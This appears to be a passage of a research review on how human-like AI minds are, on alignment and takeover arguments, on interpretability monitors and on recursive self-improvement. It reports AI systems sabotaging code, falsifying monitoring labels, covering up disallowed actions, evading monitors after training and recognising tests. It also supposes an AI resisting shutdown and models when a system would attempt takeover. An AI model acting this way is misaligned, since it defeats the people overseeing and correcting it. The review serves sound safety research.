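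This would explain why some models began expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world after researchers trained them to put security flaws into code without being asked. A malicious character might want to do all of these things, which otherwise have little in common. The wider change did not occur when the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, since a helpful character would also comply. In GPT-4o, the internal pattern that most strongly controlled the wider misbehaviour was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text.

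The character a model takes on need not be human. When Claude Opus 4 was given the start of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI takeover. Its later training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the plan probably came from the ideas about machines that models learn from human writing.

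Many of these findings came before the account that explains them, so they support it less than successful predictions would. Marks and colleagues also attribute some very unhuman mistakes, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model's limited ability to play its character. That may be true, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and strange behaviour counts as a performance error, it is hard to say what would refute the account. In one of the better tests, which changed the initial training text, more descriptions of well-behaved AI produced a better-behaved assistant and more descriptions of harmful AI produced a worse one, as the account predicts.

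Another experiment raises the question of whether there is more to the model than the Assistant character. Researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip would decide between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and had the model continue the message. In one example, it chose the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Before its later training, the same model typically gave the two sides about equal chances. Since the model was writing the user's words, the preference had spread beyond the Assistant. Marks and colleagues don't think this settles whether the model merely runs the character, as a computer runs a program, or has aims of its own.

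Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, is more doubtful that we can rely on a human-like character. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki argues that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process from human intelligence, so we can't assume that it follows human principles or extends them to new situations as people do. Pachocki cites an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a limit on manipulating people but took other actions that went against the spirit of the values they had learned. Pachocki also expects a model's well-behaved character to weaken if developers keep training the model to achieve very hard goals, because it can learn to bend its principles to permit whatever achieves the goal.

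AI systems' different origin is a reason to doubt that they think like humans, but it doesn't prove that they don't. Learning to predict what people wrote strongly pushes a model towards resembling them. Pachocki's examples show that good values can fail to carry over to new situations, which matters a great deal for safety. But they don't show that the underlying motives are alien, since people also bend their principles to reach a goal.

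The two essays therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, and Pachocki says only that we can't assume human-like values. The possibility that Pierucci and colleagues raise is a separate one, because a system with unfamiliar concepts could still have familiar aims, and people might find an alien aim easy to describe.

### Would more reinforcement learning make systems less human-like?

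More reinforcement learning would probably make AI systems think less like people, though not equally in every sense. Reinforcement learning rewards results, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way. Networks trained entirely by reinforcement learning, without any human games to copy, have learned to play chess and Go better than any person. Language models start from human text, so the effect on them depends on whether later training teaches new abilities or mostly draws out old ones. Marks and colleagues cite evidence for both. Models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models trained on hard chess puzzles seemed to gain new skills.

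AI systems already solve problems with a mixture of human and non-human methods, and their problem-solving steps are the part of their thinking most likely to become less human. Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't favour the methods taught in school over any others that work. Developers could also reward the model for writing out readable steps, but those steps can differ from the ones it uses internally.

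AI systems behave partly like humans, and the effect of reinforcement learning on this will probably depend on the task. Where answers can be checked, it should remove human errors along with other errors. On questions of judgement, there is little sign so far that it makes models less human-like. Kraishan twice compared a reasoning model with a separately trained version without extended reasoning, using DeepSeek and Qwen models. Irrelevant details swayed the reasoning models slightly more, but neither difference was statistically reliable. In the CogGym experiments, models were still getting better at matching people in 2026, after developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, though larger models may account for much of that improvement.

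Many of the concepts found inside models are recognisably human, and these will probably last. Marks and colleagues report that patterns identified before later training usually keep their meaning afterwards. Reinforcement learning could still add new concepts, and those might be the hardest for researchers to recognise.

The evidence on motives favours describing the assistants that people used up to early 2026 as having a human-like character. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this account becoming less accurate during 2025, when training on difficult goals grew substantially, but they call this an impression rather than a measurement. Their impression is weak evidence about systems that spend much more of their training pursuing such goals, and Pachocki's expectation that the character will erode in those systems is plausible.

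Developers could test all four senses directly by saving copies of one model at several stages of reinforcement learning and giving each copy the same psychology experiments, arithmetic traces and coin-flip messages. The copies would have the same size and initial training, so any steady drift away from human results would be much easier to attribute to reinforcement learning.

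## What would follow if advanced AI were human-like, or if it were not?

In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen described a dilemma in which either result of such an experiment could be bad news. If human-level AI works the way people do, developers could scale it up easily, and progress may be very fast. If it doesn't, people can't use their familiarity with human minds to tell what it is trying to do.

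### The dilemma, premise by premise

Benson-Tilsen counts a system as "human-like" only if it shares most of the underlying processes that give people their abilities. Nobody yet understands most of these processes. Getting angry or being slow at arithmetic doesn't make a system human-like. Benson-Tilsen accepts that real systems could fall anywhere between the extremes, and the mixed evidence so far suggests they fall somewhere in between.

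The case that human-like AI would scale easily is that software could avoid some limits of human brains. Software might be expanded to hold ten times as many ideas, which a brain can't be. New ideas may come from combining old ones, and the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of ideas, from about 500,000 pairs for a thousand ideas to about 50 million for ten thousand. Developers could also copy one scientist's most productive habits of thought into ten thousand minds. Because software doesn't age, a single mind could follow a research programme for several human lifetimes and learn from the results.

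An alien system would be hard to direct, the argument goes, because people could not predict its behaviour from their own experience. You can guess what a friend will do with a coffee cup because you use coffee cups in much the same way. With an alien system, you have only its past behaviour to go on. Patterns in past behaviour tend to stop holding when a system starts using its abilities in new ways, and a system that becomes very capable will probably do that many times.

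### Fast progress doesn't require a human-like mind

Most of the advantages in the scaling argument come from the AI being software. Developers can copy any program, run it faster or give it more memory, however it works inside. Being human-like would mainly add some assurance that the system has everything a good researcher needs.

Resemblance to human minds wouldn't guarantee fast progress either. Suppose a laboratory has a hundred times as many pairs of ideas to consider but can test only ten times as many. Unless it also gets better at choosing which pairs to test, it will make only about ten times as many discoveries. Ten thousand copies of one AI would also all have the same blind spots.

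Benson-Tilsen expects fast progress in some sense whether or not AI is human-like. A system could therefore be both alien and easy to scale, which would be worse than either problem alone.

### Constraining a system nobody understands

An alien system could still be reliable if something outside it constrains what it does. Benson-Tilsen suggests law, negotiation and mathematical proof as possible examples. If Lean has checked a proof, mathematicians can rely on it without knowing how an AI system found it.

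However, Lean checks only the proof, so it wouldn't detect that the system had broken into another company's computers to get more processing power. Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone could specify adequate rules for a mind that keeps growing unless they understood what drives it. That seems right for a system that keeps finding new ways to act, but less so for one with fixed abilities and a short list of tools.

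### From alien motives to disaster

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that alien motives would lead to human extinction. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before joining Anthropic, reconstructs their central argument roughly as follows:

1. Current methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training.
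2. What such a system most wants is a world with almost nothing in it that people value.
3. A superintelligent system could take over the world and get what it most wants.
4. Building superintelligence with current methods would therefore produce such a world.

Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants, yet people invented contraception. Carlsmith points out that early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution couldn't make them want it directly. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean early in its training, so further training could make it want to be honest and helpful, though it could also understand these concepts without caring about them. Carlsmith still finds it plausible that AI systems will have strange drives, and mainly disputes that these would lead to disaster.

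Yudkowsky and Soares expect at least one of a system's many drives to be impossible to satisfy fully, so that it always has some use for more resources. Carlsmith replies that a slight interest in taking over isn't enough to make a system try. It may also be averse to failing, or to the act itself. In a simplified version, let $p$ be the chance that a takeover succeeds, $G$ the system's gain from success, $F$ its loss from failure, and $R$ its reluctance to do such a thing at all, all compared with carrying on as instructed. It would try only if

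$$pG > (1-p)F + R.$$

With illustrative values of $G = 10$, $F = 20$ and $R = 3$, the system would try only if its chance of success exceeded about 77%. When success is certain, $F$ no longer matters and only the reluctance $R$ could prevent the attempt. If $R$ were above 10, the system would never try.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about how easy a takeover would be. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat it as almost effortless for the AI. That may be true of a vastly superhuman system, but people have a better chance of restricting systems of intermediate ability. Carlsmith hopes those systems could then do much of the research needed to make their successors safe.

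### What Carlsmith thinks safety requires

Carlsmith traces the argument to an older assumption that an AI's values must be exactly right. That would be true if people gave a system permanent control of the world and let it pursue its favourite outcome as hard as it could. But by the same reasoning, a system with perfect values would also take over, since control would help it promote them. Carlsmith instead proposes building systems that follow instructions without seizing power or resisting correction.

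The motives that matter most for this aim concern actions more than outcomes. Someone who simply refuses to lie will not tell a lie now, even if that means telling five later. Trying to minimise the total number of lies in the world could give a system a reason to seek power over everyone who might tell one, but simply refusing to lie does not.

Motives of this kind could be somewhat alien and still keep people safe. Carlsmith imagines a system that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The difference would lead to catastrophe only if it arose in a situation the system meets and led the system to seize power. Similarly, Carlsmith thinks image classifiers recognise cats reliably enough in most unfamiliar photographs, even though they make some mistakes that no person would make, especially on pictures designed to fool them.

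The comparison with photographs is limited in an important way, because a classifier doesn't choose its photographs but a system pursuing a difficult goal chooses among plans. If, for illustration, its constraint wrongly permitted one dangerous plan in a million and it considered ten million dangerous plans, about ten would get through, and one of those might be its most effective plan. Carlsmith recognises a version of this problem, in which a system blocked from one harmful route finds the nearest one still open. A perfectly human idea of honesty would not solve it, because there may be ways to take over without lying. Making honesty an absolute constraint could make the system useless, because it might become preoccupied with the tiny chance that any given sentence is false.

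Carlsmith's earlier *Giving AIs safe motivations* sets out a four-step plan. First, developers make a system follow instructions where it has no real opportunity to seize power. Second, they make sure that it isn't faking. Third, they study how its behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict what it will do when it has such an opportunity. Fourth, they give it instructions that rule out seizing power. Alien motives would mainly make it harder to detect faking and to predict behaviour in new situations.

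Carlsmith shows that disaster doesn't follow from alien motives alone, which seriously weakens the case for treating disaster as nearly certain. But nobody has shown that the four steps will work, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange drives in systems smarter than people.

### What if AI systems are too much like people?

People resist being killed or brainwashed, so a system that closely resembled a person would probably resist being shut down or retrained. It might also want power for its own sake, lie to avoid blame, or resent working under constant surveillance for no pay. If language models learn to play characters from human writing, which contains many examples of how people react to such treatment, they could act out that resentment whether or not they feel anything.

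Some recent misconduct by AI systems is the kind a dishonest employee might commit, but it doesn't show that the systems had human-like motives, because deceit helps with many different goals. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* presented case studies of models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying labels for AI monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, mentions AI systems trying to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

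Another approach is to deliberately give AI human-like social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* reasons that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI probably can too. Nobody yet knows what code would produce good social motives. Even if someone did, a human-like AI with thousands of copies might be far more capable than everyone else. Societies cope with ambitious people partly because no individual has that advantage.

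### Testing AI with exams made for people

A law exam tests only a small part of a lawyer's work, but it helps predict how well people will do the job because those who score well can usually do many things it doesn't test, such as remembering what a client said yesterday. If exam scores and job performance had a correlation of 0.5 among human candidates, for example, we would expect someone who scored two standard deviations above average on the exam to perform about one standard deviation above average at work. That prediction applies only to people, so an AI system with the same score might be much better or much worse at the job.

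Pierucci and colleagues note that Pachocki makes a similar point, that no single scale allows a direct comparison of machine and human intelligence. Early in 2026, leading models had trouble counting objects in a picture, which would be very strange in a person who could answer expert-level science questions. An exam could still be useful if evaluators showed that scores predicted job performance across many AI systems. They would have to check this again for new models, because developers can train a model for the exam without making it better at the job.

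### Reading what a system is thinking

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. It warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade. Reading a model's written reasoning is probably the easiest of these techniques, but it helps only if the writing reflects the process that produced the answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

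Researchers can now translate some of a model's internal activity into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a list of the model's internal numbers in words, and another copy to recreate the numbers from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for recreating the numbers accurately, so a useful description has to carry information about the model's internal state. When Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which Claude internally represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output.

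The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true. A description could contain a false statement that happens to help the second copy, or leave out a detail that barely changes the numbers but matters for safety. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore confirmed their audit findings by other methods.

Researchers use another tool, the Jacobian lens, to look for internal patterns that make particular words more likely later in a model's output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate ideas a model uses in its reasoning. The lens may miss the most alien concepts because it is designed to find those a model could put into words. Pierucci and colleagues argue that researchers could still locate the pattern for such a concept, change it and record the effects without being able to say what it means.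 A monitor could then raise an alarm whenever a pattern that had led to harmful behaviour became active.

According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team substantially changed its priorities over the year to December 2026. A complete account of how a model works has proved difficult to produce, and the team now concentrates on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had made by December 2025. Lindsey reports that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. For now, an auditor should treat a translation as a lead to investigate, and check it against what the system did.

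### Will safe behaviour carry over?

An employer may trust someone with a large budget after ten years of honest work with small ones. That trust relies on long experience of how people respond to responsibility, and employers still sometimes get it wrong. With an AI system, especially one that doesn't think like a human, a good record in familiar settings is weaker evidence of how it will behave in unfamiliar ones.

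Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent system to face situations radically unlike its training all the time, because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith thinks developers could reduce the difference by making a system more capable while it has no opportunity to seize power, testing it thoroughly at its new level, and only then giving it more access. This is sensible, but it takes time, and a company whose AI was improving quickly might not wait.

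Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reports that training on text about how evaluations work made models score as safer on benchmarks, and that training on text about monitors led models to evade them. A better safety score after such training may therefore not mean that a model is safer in ordinary use. The digest also reports that alignment training generalised better when it taught models the reasons for good behaviour in varied contexts.

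Developers can test for this by leaving whole kinds of situation out of safety training and then checking how the system behaves in them. They would have to avoid training on the results, because that would make those situations familiar.

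## How could AI improve AI, and when would the process speed itself up?

Developers can only test a system thoroughly at each new level of ability if the next level doesn't arrive too soon. How soon it arrives depends partly on how well AI can improve AI, and there are several things it could improve:

- The software around a model, which decides what the model reads and which tools it can use. The Darwin Gödel Machine, built in 2025 by researchers at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI, is a coding agent that rewrites its own software. Its score on a set of real programming problems rose from 20% to 50%, although the language model inside it never changed.
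- Training data. Microsoft trained its Phi-4 model largely on text that other models had written.
- A model's weights. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.
- Training algorithms. AlphaEvolve, which cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%, searches for faster ways to do calculations such as matrix multiplication.
- Chips. Google DeepMind's AlphaChip arranges the components on a chip, and Genewein and colleagues mention that AlphaEvolve has improved circuits in production chips.

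Some of these improvements can feed into the next one much sooner than others. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) writes that an agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, while better initial training takes months and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the shortest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because there is a limit to how much better software can improve the performance of an unchanged model.

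Existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at finding further ones. But as of September 2026 nobody had shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a 2026 survey by Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues.

### Why automating research is not enough

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. In a research note for METR (2026), the economists Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some writers use it whenever AI's abilities feed back into AI development, and others only when that feedback is strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses "full recursive self-improvement" for systems that can build their own successors.

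Whitfill and Cunningham avoid the term and ask whether the feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this acceleration from automation. AI can automate research once its improvements are at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration also requires progress to keep getting faster with no extra people or chips, a step missing from Good's argument for an intelligence explosion.

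Automating research could still cause a very large jump. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level systems need about as much computing power as today's. But progress could slow even with a workforce that large if new ideas become harder to find faster than the workforce improves.

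### A model of the feedback loop

Let $A$ be software efficiency, meaning how much AI capability developers get from a given amount of computing power. Let $L$ be research labour and $E$ experiment compute, the computing power researchers use to test ideas. A simple model of software progress, adapted from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,\bigl(L^{a}E^{1-a}\bigr)^{b}A^{-c}.$$

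The left-hand side is the growth rate of $A$, and $k$ is a constant. The weight $a$, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with experiment compute. The exponent $b$ measures how much faster progress gets when both increase, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent $c$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

With a fixed number of human researchers and fixed experiment compute, the growth rate is proportional to $A^{-c}$, so progress slows down as $A$ rises. Now suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed number of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, those chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Substituting this into the equation gives

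$$\frac{\dot A}{A} \propto A^{ab-c}.$$

Progress speeds itself up if $ab$ is greater than $c$ and slows down if $ab$ is less than $c$. For example, suppose $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$, and the first doubling of $A$ takes six months.

| | $c = 0.3$ | $c = 0.5$ | $c = 0.7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the growth rate with each doubling of $A$ | +15% | None | −13% |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
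| Time for all ten doublings | 2.9 years | 5 years | 10.1 years |

Even at $c = 0.7$, where progress keeps slowing down, AI labour makes it far faster than it would otherwise be. With only a fixed number of human researchers and the same time for the first doubling, ten doublings would take about a century.

In this model, automation could also bring rapid progress without self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose that at $c = 0.7$ a company replaces its researchers with an AI workforce 16 times as productive. The growth rate immediately quadruples, then falls by 13% with each doubling of $A$. After ten doublings, which take about two and a half years, the growth rate has returned to its original level, but software is a thousand times as efficient. A government could find this as hard to handle as self-sustaining acceleration.

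One weakness of the model is that it treats improvements in AI as adding more researchers, without making them more intelligent. Ord notes that this makes it a model of a "labour explosion". Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, gains in ability could matter more than the model assumes.

### If labour can't replace experiments

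In the model, enough labour can always make up for scarce experiment compute. Economists relax this assumption with a more general formula for research effort. With equal weights on labour and compute, it is

$$F = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is negative, labour and compute are poor substitutes. If both start at 1 and labour alone then grows without limit, research effort approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$. For $\rho = -0.2$ the ceiling is 32, close to the thirtyfold limit on the speed of software progress in Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. For $\rho = -1$ the ceiling is 2. Near the ceiling, extra AI researchers add almost nothing, and the growth rate falls as ideas get harder to find.

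Poor substitution therefore rules out lasting self-sustaining acceleration as long as ideas get harder to find, but it could still allow a very large temporary acceleration. At thirty times today's speed, a year of software progress would take about 12 days.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other. They used 27 yearly observations of four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to see how the ratio of compute to staff changed as computing power became cheaper relative to wages. The elasticity of substitution is above 1 when two inputs are good substitutes and 0 when neither can replace the other at all. They estimated it at 2.58, which would give AI labour considerable scope to replace experiments.

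They then assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, each experiment needs more compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck by itself, because it also lets companies build more ambitious models. AI researchers would also have to get better at using small experiments to predict what will work in large ones.

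The data are too weak to settle which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Under this assumption, the number of full-size experiments never changes in their data. Cunningham and colleagues mention a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three, though the definitions may differ.

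A shortage of compute for training could also slow progress, because some software improvements are worth more in larger models. In experiments described in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the transformer matched an older design with 6.3 times less compute in small training runs and 26 times less in runs 30 times as large. If companies stopped making models larger, they might get much less from new algorithms of this kind. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies may have found so many algorithms that suit large models because they expected to build such models. With fixed compute, they would have more reason to look for other kinds.

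### If every generation takes time

The equation also assumes that each improvement helps with the next one immediately. At $c = 0.3$ it implies infinite efficiency after about four years, which is obviously wrong. Some of the largest training runs take three months or more, and a model can't help design its successor until it has been trained.

Ord discusses an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AIs working as researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. The AIs then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, only five fit into those four years, for a 32-fold gain. After that, speed would still increase 16-fold every year.

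If each generation takes at least some minimum time, growth can't become infinite in finite time, but it can still be extremely fast. If each generation brought a larger improvement than the last, progress could outpace any exponential. Ord thinks it more plausible that growth would speed up while generations get shorter, settle at a fast exponential once they can't get any shorter, and then level off. Developers may be able to avoid some of the wait between generations by repeatedly improving the same model after its initial training, though Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

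### If evaluation can't keep up

AI systems doing research could produce far more ideas than anyone can check. Suppose human evaluators account for 40% of labour's contribution to research and their number stays fixed. Only the other 60% then grows with $A$, so the exponent $ab$ in the model falls from 0.5 to 0.3. At $c = 0.3$, this change turns accelerating progress into steady progress.

Replacing the evaluators with a cheap test helps only if the test is accurate. If one proposed change in a hundred is a real improvement, a test that passes 80% of real improvements and 5% of other changes would pass about six changes in every hundred. Only about one in seven of those would be a real improvement. A more productive AI workforce would then add more changes to the next model, most of them useless or harmful.

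Evaluation is easiest when a program can measure the result, such as how fast some code runs. Testing whether a new architecture works in the largest models could take an entire training run. AI will therefore probably improve some parts of the process much sooner than others, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts". If two stages each account for half the cost of training, making one free only halves the total. After that, progress depends on the stage AI hasn't improved. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples, which may quickly clear the low branches but be unable to reach the high ones.

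The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might keep getting better at optimising algorithms without getting much better at work whose quality is hard to judge. Progress in software efficiency would then meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, but it might have little effect on most of the economy. The gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks could therefore persist even if AI research speeds up a great deal.

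### Recursive criticality and the wider picture

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar condition by treating improvements a little like infections. An epidemic grows if each case causes more than one new case. Burtsev's reproduction number for AI is

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi\, g}{\sigma},$$

where $g$ is how much an improvement could raise later research productivity, $\chi$ is the share of this gain that survives testing and reaches the next system, and $\sigma$ is how quickly further progress gets harder. (Burtsev writes $a$ where this formula has $g$.) When $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones.

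In the growth model, if every gain survives testing, $\mathcal{R}$ is $ab/c$, which is about 1.7 at $c = 0.3$ and 0.7 at $c = 0.7$. Self-amplification doesn't require automation in Burtsev's version, where people can stay involved as long as they evaluate and use AI's contributions efficiently. Extra money or staff can also speed up progress without changing $\mathcal{R}$, so fast progress alone doesn't show that AI is driving it.

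Burtsev adds three things that the growth model leaves out. One is delay, which limits how fast an improvement can multiply. Even when research is very fast, the effect grows by at most a factor of $\mathcal{R}$ per development cycle. With $\mathcal{R} = 1.5$, it grows by at most a factor of 2.25 a year with six-month cycles, or about five with three-month cycles.

Companies also learn from each other. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and improvements at either one add 0.4 at the other. Neither would accelerate alone, but together they would, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1. An inspector who looked at each company separately would miss the combined effect.

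Finally, acceleration can end, because progress gets harder as a research approach nears its limits. This eventually pushes $\mathcal{R}$ below 1, though a new approach could raise it again. Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that efficiency could still increase by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI fully automates the research. Effective compute, which combines software efficiency with physical computing power, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this increase would equal 6 to 16 years of progress at that rate. Even six years of progress would be a very large change if it happened within a year or two.

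Genewein and colleagues consider four paths beyond human-level AI: recursive improvement, more computing power, new paradigms, and large groups of AI systems working together. Several could happen at once. They estimate that each year chips improve about 1.5-fold, investment in them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold. They expect growth to slow eventually, but say it is unknown when obstacles would start to matter.

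Their wider picture matters because the condition for self-sustaining acceleration deliberately leaves out growth in computing power. Suppose again that $c = 0.7$, and that software efficiency initially triples each year. If experiment compute grew 3.3-fold a year, about as fast as the world's stock of AI chips has been growing, software progress would speed up until efficiency was growing nearly 20-fold a year. This acceleration would not be self-sustaining, because it would depend on a continuing supply of new chips. Cunningham and colleagues add that revenue from better AI can pay for those chips, although this loop is slower than one through software alone.

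### What have researchers estimated?

In the growth model, progress speeds itself up if $a \times b/c$ is greater than 1. Researchers can estimate $b/c$ from the period when humans did nearly all the work. If software progress was steady while labour and compute grew, their growth must have just offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. This gives

$$\frac{b}{c} = \frac{g_A}{a\,g_L + (1-a)\,g_E},$$

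where $g_A$, $g_L$ and $g_E$ are the growth rates of software efficiency, labour and compute.

Ho and Whitfill apply this formula to OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. They use growth rates of 1.1 for software efficiency (a tripling each year), 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for compute, and infer from spending that compute has a weight of about two-thirds. These figures make $b/c$ roughly 0.96. With a weight of one-third on labour, $a \times b/c$ is about 0.3, which is far too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

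They also tried measuring research effort by the number of published papers. This gave central estimates of $b/c$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but the 90% ranges were wide, with one running from 0.4 to 2.7.

Chan and colleagues use the averages behind these estimates, $b = 1.40$ and $c = 1.01$, in a model without a compute bottleneck. Each doubling of software efficiency then raises the growth rate by 31%, and progress becomes ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But if labour has a weight of only one-third, the same values make each doubling lower the growth rate by about 31%. Whether AI research speeds itself up or slows down therefore depends on an assumption about compute that nobody has tested well. The value of $b$ is suspicious too, because it implies that doubling research effort more than doubles the rate of progress.

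Even the rate of past software progress is uncertain. Estimates for initial training run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess for all training is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that it is between twofold and 50-fold. If the other OpenAI figures stay the same, that range gives a $b/c$ between 0.6 and 3.4. With labour's weight at one-third, acceleration would be self-sustaining only at the very top of the range.

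The estimates disagree partly because researchers have to infer software progress from the gains that computing power doesn't explain. Companies were improving their software and building larger models at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Some of the gains may also have come from better training data instead of better algorithms. Research effort is also hard to measure. Counting only OpenAI's staff and compute leaves out ideas from universities and other companies, while counting papers leaves out work that companies never publish.

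Cunningham and colleagues instead allow for AI getting smarter as well as more numerous. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and find that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have both tripled each year. Under these assumptions, progress speeds itself up if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. Reports from Anthropic's staff suggest around 9%, which is probably too high because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

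The threshold depends on the uncertain rate of software progress. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and everything else stays the same, the threshold falls to about 7%. METR considers the link from capability to faster research the least certain part of the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no evidence that measures it directly. They also think the link is getting stronger, so even a correct estimate for earlier models could be too low for the next one.

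## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues found almost no direct evidence of how much AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence since then comes from inside one company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup is now due to AI.

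### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff spent eleven weeks assessing Anthropic, finishing on 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time employees on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use models for free, mostly to analyse data. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

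The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. AECI combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. METR compared how fast these scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
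| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumptions behind the scale, so the range from 1.1 to 2.9 is a better guide to how much we know. Much of that range comes from assumptions about how difficulty is spread across the benchmark tasks. When a model goes from solving 80% of a benchmark to solving 90%, how much it has improved depends on how much harder the remaining tasks are, which nobody can observe directly. An assumption that stretches the top of the scale makes recent progress look faster. Brinsa notes that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

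METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the other developers' scores a poor basis for judging Anthropic's.

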